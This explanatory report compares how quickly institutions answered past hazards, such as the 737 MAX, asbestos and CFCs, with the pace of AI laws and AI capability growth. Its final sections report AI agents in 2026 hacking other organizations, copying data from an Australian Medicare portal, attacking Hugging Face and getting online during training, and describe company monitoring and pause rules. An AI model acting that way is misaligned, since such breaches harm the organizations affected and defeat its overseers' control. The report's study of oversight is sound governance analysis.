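On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Investigators soon suspected new software that could push the plane's nose down repeatedly when a single sensor gave a false reading. Within nine days the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots how to handle the fault. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

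On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the EU the day after that. The United States grounded it on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the plane had followed a similar path to a Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018.

The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash, which killed everyone on an Ethiopian flight, and 135 days after its first. After the first crash, the FAA had judged the chance of another within a few months small enough to accept. That estimate wasn't absurd, since only a few hundred of the planes were in service, but it depended on how well pilots would cope with a confusing emergency.

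The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. Congress tightened the rules for approving aircraft in December 2020, more than two years after the first crash. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, killing nobody, the FAA grounded about 170 planes the next day.

| Response | First credible warning | Took effect | Lag | Was it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in recombinant DNA work | July 1973 | July 1974 | 1 year | Yes, though the danger proved minimal |
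| US guidelines on recombinant DNA | July 1973 | July 1976 | 3 years | Yes, with the same doubt |
| US ban on CFCs in most spray cans | June 1974 | Late 1978 | About 4.3 years | It bought time for a treaty |
| Montreal Protocol | June 1974 | July 1989 | 15 years | Yes, after reversible damage |
| Y2K repairs | September 1993 | By January 2000 | Up to 6.3 years | Yes, though the need is disputed |
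| US grounding of the 737 MAX | October 2018 | March 2019 | 135 days | No for the second crash, yes for any third |

### Asbestos and the late lessons

The European Environment Agency's collection has the opposite selection problem. All 14 of its case studies concern hazards that governments first treated as harmless. Many of its contributors also took part in the events they describe, such as Joe Farman, who discovered the ozone hole and wrote the chapter on CFCs.

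Asbestos is the most extreme case of delay. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles were jagged like glass. Officials ignored her report without refuting it, according to Gee and Greenberg in *Asbestos*. A government study later found that two thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more had the lung disease asbestosis, and Britain introduced dust rules in 1931, 33 years after Deane's warning. By 1968 it had prosecuted only two companies under those rules. Britain decided to ban all asbestos in 1998, a century after Deane's report.

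One reason for the delay was that asbestos takes 10 to 40 years to cause disease. By the time researchers had measured the harm from past exposure, factories had usually become less dusty, so their owners could argue that present conditions were safe. Nobody could refute this until another generation of workers had fallen ill. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna".

American and Canadian insurers acted sooner, which fits the argument that markets react early. By 1918 they were refusing to cover asbestos workers. But the industry kept growing, and insurers later forgot the precaution and faced enormous claims. By 1965 experts widely accepted that asbestos caused a deadly cancer, but the Netherlands did not ban it until 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that even a ban as late as 1965 would have spared 34,000 of the country's expected 52,600 victims.

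The collection's preface, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, blames a lack of political will more than a lack of trusted information. That explanation fits asbestos after 1930 better than in the years before, when officials could have gathered the evidence but did not.

### How common are false alarms?

A government that acted on every early warning would often act unnecessarily. The agency's editors invited industry representatives to suggest examples of unnecessary action for the 2001 volume, but found none convincing enough to include. In the second volume, published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reviewed 88 cases that critics had called overregulation. It counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and scientists later had high confidence that the risk did not exist.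 Only four cases qualified. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and scientists had not settled another third.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their study shows that critics had exaggerated their case, but it provides little evidence of how often warnings turn out to be wrong. Their definition of a false alarm excludes scares on which governments never acted, such as the claim that a measles vaccine caused autism, and an undecided case may still prove to be a false alarm. Comparing the four false alarms with the 14 late responses in the 2001 volume would not give a meaningful ratio, because neither set is a random sample.

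One of the four was a very fast response. In January 1976 a new swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Officials remembered that in 1957 they had given only about a quarter of the vaccine before the main outbreaks began, and that in 1968 they had recognized a new strain too late. Within two months President Ford decided to vaccinate everyone in the country. A member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this. About 40 million people got the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and the campaign caused some deaths.

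The decision was still defensible given what officials knew. The programme was to cost $135 million, and the 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent all the harm from a similar pandemic, the programme was worth the money as long as the chance of one was above about 3.5 per cent, ignoring side effects. A policy of acting on small chances of large disasters will produce many false alarms even when it works well.

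### Measuring lag across many cases

No sound study has measured how long institutions take to respond across a broad, representative range of technologies, so the closest evidence comes from single fields. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examined medicines withdrawn from sale, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first published report of a harmful reaction to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and a quarter of the drugs took 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960 the median was three years, but the lag did not consistently shorten after that. Doctors reported reactions to newer drugs sooner, but regulators did not act any faster once the reactions had been reported.

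These figures could understate or overstate the lags. The study includes only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so it leaves out any dangerous ones still on sale, whose lags have not ended. But the first report was often an anecdote about a few patients, which would not always count as a credible warning. Many drugs withdrawn in one country also stayed on sale elsewhere, and only 9 per cent of the 462 were withdrawn worldwide.

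GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took more than seven years on average to develop and issue a safety standard between 1981 and 2010, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. Officials and outside experts blamed additional procedures, changing priorities and strict review by the courts. The full response took longer, because these figures leave out the years before OSHA began work on a standard and the time employers then had to comply. Medicines and workplaces also had specialized regulators throughout, which makes them easier cases than a technology that nobody yet regulates.

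### Six conditions for speed

The four successes, and the slower cases, suggest several conditions that might help institutions act quickly.

| Condition | A fast response | A slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline or visible measurement | Y2K: everyone knew the date, and engineers could test a system by setting its clock forward | Asbestos: disease appeared decades after exposure |
| Few actors | Recombinant DNA: a small field with one main funder | Pandemic Agreement: the WHO's members must agree on the annex |
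| Existing legal powers | 737 MAX after the second crash: the FAA could ground planes at once | Credit default swaps: no American regulator could write rules for most of them |
| Affordable substitute | CFCs in American spray cans, which makers could replace with cheap gases or pumps | CFCs in refrigerators, which had no ready replacement |
| Harm traceable to its cause | 737 MAX after the second crash: satellite data linked the two crashes within days | Social media and teenagers: researchers disagreed for years |
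| Recent similar disaster | South Korea's COVID-19 tests, after MERS | 737 MAX after the first crash |

Like the other conditions, a deadline doesn't guarantee that institutions will act in time. Agencies missed most of their early deadlines under the Dodd-Frank Act, and legislators could excuse them. Deadlines seem to work best when nobody can move them, as with the year 2000 deadline for fixing computer date errors.

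Millions of organizations fixed their Y2K problems on time because each expected to suffer if it didn't, so fast action doesn't require a small number of actors. The number of actors probably matters more when each has to give something up for the benefit of all, as biologists did in 1974 and CFC producers did after 1987.

Legal powers allow institutions to act quickly but do not guarantee that they will. The FAA had the same authority after the first crash as after the second, and the Federal Reserve could have set national mortgage standards from 1994. OSHA can issue temporary emergency standards for urgent hazards, as GAO points out, but a court overturned the one it issued on asbestos in 1983, and it did not issue another until 2021. Such powers are also not always necessary, since Berg and his colleagues had no legal authority over other laboratories.

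A substitute is not enough either. Asbestos had substitutes for most uses by the 1970s, and some American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead since the 1940s. Gee and Greenberg blame the slow change partly on cartels, which held the substitutes back, and partly on the low price of asbestos, which did not include the cost of the illness it caused.

Officials can also act before they are sure what is causing the harm, if acting causes little disruption. In September 1854 the physician John Snow told the authorities in London that people were catching cholera from a public water pump. Most medical experts rejected his theory, but the authorities removed the pump's handle the next day. Had Snow been wrong, they would only have annoyed some local residents. The outbreak was already declining, so the effect was probably modest. The Montreal Protocol required far more expensive changes,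 yet governments signed it before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

Experience with a recent disaster does not reliably help institutions respond to the next threat. South Korea learned useful lessons from MERS, but Canada gained much less from SARS, and memories of the 1957 and 1968 flu pandemics led American officials to launch a vaccination campaign that proved unnecessary.

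These cases cannot prove that any of these conditions makes institutions act faster. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and there are only about a dozen cases, chosen by someone who knew the outcomes. The conditions also tend to occur together. For instance, a field with few actors is more likely to have a single funder or regulator who already holds power over it.

Comparisons within one case are more informative, because more of the circumstances stay the same. American spray cans and refrigerators used the same kinds of chemical, and the same government received the same warning about both, so the substitutes probably explain much of the difference in speed. The two 737 MAX crashes involved the same plane, regulator and legal powers, but more than one thing was different the second time. The FAA had better evidence and the memory of a recent disaster, and China, the EU and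 other countries grounded the plane before the FAA did, leaving the United States almost alone in letting it fly.

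## How long did the first AI laws take, and how far did AI move meanwhile?

The European Commission proposed the first broad law on AI in April 2021, with few of the advantages that helped biologists in 1974 or the FAA in 2019. Nobody could point to a recent AI disaster, no regulator had specific powers over AI models, and the European Parliament and the governments of 27 countries had to agree on the text. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for the most capable models in August 2026, 64 months after the proposal.

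### The EU AI Act and ChatGPT

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what people used them for. It would ban a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour. Makers of systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or running a power grid, would have to test them, keep records and allow for human oversight. Chatbot makers would have to do little more than tell people they were talking to a machine.

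This scheme had no obvious place for a model that can write essays, screen applicants and write code. Its developer sells one product for thousands of purposes, and a company that puts it to a high-risk use may know little about how it works. EU governments noticed the gap before the public did. But when they agreed on a joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they left the Commission to decide later how the rules would apply to general-purpose AI.

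By common estimates, ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months of its release, and lawmakers could no longer put off deciding how to regulate models like the one behind it. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act, with specific duties for developers of large models that other companies adapt to many tasks. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that these developers should regulate themselves, partly because the three governments wanted to protect young European companies such as Mistral.

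The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

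The EU therefore wrote the part of the Act that matters most for catastrophic risk in about a year. It could do this only because the Act was still unfinished. If the Act had passed in 2022, the Commission would have had to propose an amendment and begin the procedure again.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). For the next year, the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone who ignored those duties (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase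 Begins*, 2026).

### Postponement and the first inquiries

The duties for high-risk uses were also due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to allow more time for the standards and guidelines that would help companies comply, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Most of these duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

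The EU took 40 months to turn the original proposal into law but only eight to postpone part of it, and the delay took effect days before the old deadline. The comparison is a little unfair because a short amendment is easier to pass than a whole law. The EU can also add rules quickly. The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, less than 13 months after the Commission proposed the amendment.

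By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine or a corrective order against any developer of a general-purpose model, but it had sent formal requests for information. In some, it asked developers of advanced models about security and outside testing. In others, it asked more than 30 companies about the training data summaries they had not published. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first of these requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

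In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers. It later asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January.

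A penalty is far from certain. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts some research and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks. The Commission's AI Office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took two years to fine X and about 19 months to fine Temu. At that pace, a fine against an AI developer would come between mid-2028 and early 2029.

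Counting from the proposal also understates how long the EU took. In June 2016, Dario Amodei and other researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which explained how AI systems with badly specified goals could cause accidents. If that was the first credible warning, the recognition lag was 4.8 years, the decision lag was 3.1 years and the implementation lag is at least 2.6 years. The total is at least 10.5 years, longer than Germany took to fine Facebook over its handling of complaints about hateful posts.

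### China's four months

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) on 11 April 2023. The final rules took effect on 15 August, four months later and less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared.

The Cyberspace Administration could act this fast because laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, passed between 2016 and 2021, already let it and other agencies write rules without a new statute. It had also been regulating recommendation algorithms since 2022 and synthetic media since January 2023, so it already kept a register of algorithms and had officials who knew how to run it. No opposition party or independent court could delay the rules, and few users stood to lose a service, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China.

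Companies still had some influence. The draft would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could do. The final version required only effective measures to improve the data and dropped the draft's specific fines. The government enforced the rules mainly by deciding who could launch a product. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public at the end of August, after officials approved them.

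The rules dealt mainly with the content AI produces for the public, including whether it upholds "core socialist values". They did not cover research or models that a company used only internally, so a laboratory could train and run a dangerous model itself without breaking them. They also did not require tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon or escape its operators' control. China therefore acted quickly because of its strong existing powers and the rules' narrow aim, as well as the lack of political opposition. Democracies could copy the register and the expertise without the censorship.

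### California, New York and Illinois

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, the first serious American attempt to regulate the most powerful models. It would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, when smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous.

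Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. According to Tam's *United States*, it took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It does not require audits or the ability to shut a model down.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in spring 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) observes that both laws, like California's, rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois also requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, two years after those in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have begun.

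A similar bill in Utah passed a House committee without dissent, but failed after the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then won a primary against a sitting state senator by more than two to one.

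### Congress and the White House

Much of the early federal effort went into stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and told other agencies to withhold some funding from states that had them. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that several parts of this plan later stalled.

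In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use them. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion.

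Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft because a single bill might have needed approval from eight House committees. In July, the Science Committee approved the parts it received, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. Another California congressman, Sam Liccardo, complained that Congress was repeating the mistake it made with social media by waiting for documented harm.

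The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would be an emergency power created in advance, like those that let the FAA ground planes. But much of the bill would take effect only after a new official had written the rules. The official would have 180 days for each of three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That may be optimistic, given the missed deadlines under the Dodd-Frank Act. The bill also leaves out the earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers, which *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes.

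The White House preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press. The promises came within months of the summer's incidents, but no court can enforce them, so the accord does not end any of the lags measured here.

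*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. On 19 November Trahan announced changes to the FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws survive. Obernolte has not agreed to them, and she may proceed without him. Incoming committee leaders are also resisting a proposed special panel on AI, which might reduce their authority.

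By early December, no federal law regulated the safety of the most powerful models. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump can veto its bills. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, the Senate's main delaying tactic. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that 60 Senate votes are probably achievable but that a strong bill would struggle to get enough votes to override a veto. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reports, or for attaching AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass.

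### How far AI moved

METR, an American research organization that tests AI models, has a measure that makes it possible to compare these delays with technical progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, most of them in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Some took people seconds and others took many hours. Models generally succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer, so for each model the researchers fitted a curve of roughly this form:

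P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. The chance is one half when t equals h, so a model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though it may finish them in minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that models reached 80 per cent success only on tasks about a fifth as long, or 12 minutes in this example.

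Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days. The table applies that rate to the time each law took, counted in calendar months from its formal proposal.

| Law | Proposed | Binding or enforceable | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 0.6 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 3.2 |
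| California, from SB 1047 to SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 | 3.4 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 | 9.4 |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 80 | 11.8 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 88 | 12.9 |

Nine doublings multiply the horizon by 512, and 9.4 multiply it by more than 600. The real change was probably larger. OpenAI released GPT-3, which had a horizon of about nine seconds, a year before the EU's proposal. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with a horizon of about an hour, 400 times as long. The Commission would not get its enforcement powers for another 18 months.

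Kwa and colleagues also saw signs that the horizon had been doubling about every four months since 2024. At that rate, if a law takes two years, the horizon doubles six times in the meantime, a 64-fold increase. Parts of the Great American AI Act would have expired after three years, enough time for nine doublings, as many as in the EU's 64 months at the older rate. American states legislate much faster than the EU, but the faster pace of AI cancels out part of that advantage.

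The number of doublings shows how much the models available when a law applied differed from those lawmakers could study when writing it. Unlike the number of leaking batteries, it doesn't estimate how much harm grew during the delay, because a model with a horizon 600 times as long isn't 600 times as dangerous. METR's tasks have clear goals that a computer can usually score, whereas real work is messier and often involves other people. A task's length also doesn't determine how dangerous it is, since a harmful act might take an expert ten minutes and a month of bookkeeping is harmless. Danger also depends on what a model can access, what it tries to do and how well its developer has secured it, none of which the horizon measures.

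### Would earlier rules have been the wrong rules?

The history of the EU's AI Act is good evidence for people who think governments should wait before regulating AI. If the EU had passed its 2021 proposal within a year, the law would have barely covered the technology that soon mattered most. Even the revised version dated quickly. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that rivalled leading American ones on its release in December 2024, took an estimated 3 × 10^24 calculations to train, about a third of the Act's threshold for presuming that a model poses a systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk, but only because legislators expected the threshold to go out of date.

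The postponement also supports the case for waiting, at least for detailed rules about particular uses. The EU set a deadline for complying with standards that nobody had written yet. Companies that prepared early may have spent money on the wrong things.

This argument is weaker for rules that do not require anyone to predict the technology. A duty to report serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and an agency with the power and staff to test models would have made as much sense in 2021 as in 2026. They would also have produced the information that makes waiting worthwhile. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 may have avoided some mistakes, but SB 53 kept that bill's safety plans a year later, so the delay did not show that they were a bad idea.

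Defenders of waiting, such as Rinehart, also reply that general law applied all along. Regulators can also enforce it quickly. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release and more than three years before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for such models. OpenAI blocked Italian users, added privacy controls and an age check, and restored the service within about a month.

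But the authority's remit allowed it to object only to how OpenAI used personal data, not to what the model might help someone build. Liability law offers little protection against a disaster that comes without smaller losses first. General law therefore covers many of AI's ordinary harms but leaves a gap in protection against the worst possible ones.

Governments could also slow AI down until the law catches up. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. At the four-month rate, that is half to three quarters of a doubling. Critics called the plan too weak, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban superintelligent AI. Either proposal would give institutions more time,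 but Congress would have to pass it first.

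## How quickly have companies and governments reacted to AI incidents?

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser, had broken into other organizations' computers. The known damage was small, so these incidents help test the claim that people notice and correct early harms before a large one occurs.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations in incidents dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta also admitted that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, Google confirmed its own incident from May. A dash in the table means no date or action is known.

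| Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to those affected | Company's action | Government's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organizations, from April | By 30 July | Public disclosure on 30 July | Paused some tests and training for several weeks | European Commission sent questions in October |
| Google's incident, May | By September | — | Confirmed the incident in September | — |
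| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | Closer monitoring; apology in October | Australia accepted 18 recommendations on 10 November |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 8–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew; OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July | Paused some work at once, then some training for two weeks | California opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November |
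| OpenAI agent gets online during training, 20 September | Within minutes | — | Halted training of its most capable models for 11 days | California cited the incident in its lawsuit |

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

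OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Axios reports that in late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a test but decided the test did not need to stop.

If the June alert was the first credible warning, OpenAI had 11 days to respond before the attack began on 8 July, but it took 23 days to accept that it had a serious problem. Counting from late May, it had about six weeks and took about eight. Either way, the company recognized the danger too late to prevent the attack. The on-call staff's decision in June suggests that OpenAI had no reliable way to pick out the alert that mattered. It doesn't prove that the staff were careless, because they may see many alerts that come to nothing.

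OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that once it knew of the incident, it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. As with social media and the British lockdown, recognizing the problem took far longer than making the first decision in response.

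### Which lag was longest in the Medicare case?

The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, has the most complete set of dates. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines entered an old government portal and copied unpublished statistics. The statistics contained no personal information. This happened on 18 June US time (19 June in Australia).

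OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in training. It waited another 30 days, until 10 September, to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing a general address for reporting security flaws, which staff reportedly check once a day. Officials read the email on 11 September, but the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

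The first 54 days fall outside all three lags because nobody yet knew about the breach. If we count OpenAI's discovery of it on 11 August as the warning, the recognition lag was about 40 days. The government could do nothing for 30 of those days because OpenAI had not told it about the breach.

The decision lag was even longer. In September the government ordered a rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. Because this was a promise to act rather than a formal decision, the decision lag had reached about 11 weeks by early December and was still growing. In September a minister had said the government wanted to introduce AI safety bills by the end of the year and pass them in early 2027. If it keeps to that timetable, the decision lag will be at least 15 weeks, and implementation will come after that.

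OpenAI has since become faster at notifying governments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this let it report another unauthorized access, to a crime research database in New South Wales, within 48 hours. That is much faster than 30 days, but it is only one case and the figure comes from the company.

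Even 48 hours may be too slow for some attacks. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that AI had cut the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is right, staff who check an inbox once a day might not read an email that arrived before an attack until after it happened.

### How the company halts ended

OpenAI's halts were voluntary, and the company decided when each one ended. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Smaller runs and other research continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

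The company restarted the largest run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, to selected customers, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

OpenAI reported that the halt caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. The company now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

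On 20 September an agent got online during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but California alleges that the run continued for two more hours before people intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If that is true, and if the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI took about twice as long as its own rules allowed. It still detected this incident much faster than the Medicare breach, which it took 54 days to discover.

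This time OpenAI halted training of its most capable models. During the pause, it used AI agents to attack its own defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. The public did not learn of this until 23 October.

The day before that announcement, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards. The groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

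The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, which is short compared with the pace of AI progress. If METR's time horizon for the best models doubles every four months, 25 days is about a fifth of one doubling period. Even that figure overstates how much time the pauses gained, because OpenAI continued some training in August and its rivals did not have to stop.

### Commercial pressure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, felt this competition while the largest training run was on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes him telling reporters in August that there was "an incredible feeling of urgency to advance", and to prepare for similar development outside OpenAI. A company in that position may sincerely want its models to be safe and still want every pause to be short.

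Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to pause, which illustrates the incentive problem that Riley described. Its earlier safety policy promised to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that pledge and reserved the right to continue if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

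The change did not end voluntary pauses. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. But a company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes burdensome, which is also when the commitment matters most.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the best evidence that a company will sometimes put safety ahead of sales. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that unreliable AI is bad business, since customers would have had reason to avoid a model that exceeded its instructions. It is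 weaker evidence of how a company would handle a model that seems reliable to customers but is dangerous in other ways.

### Official inquiries and binding rules

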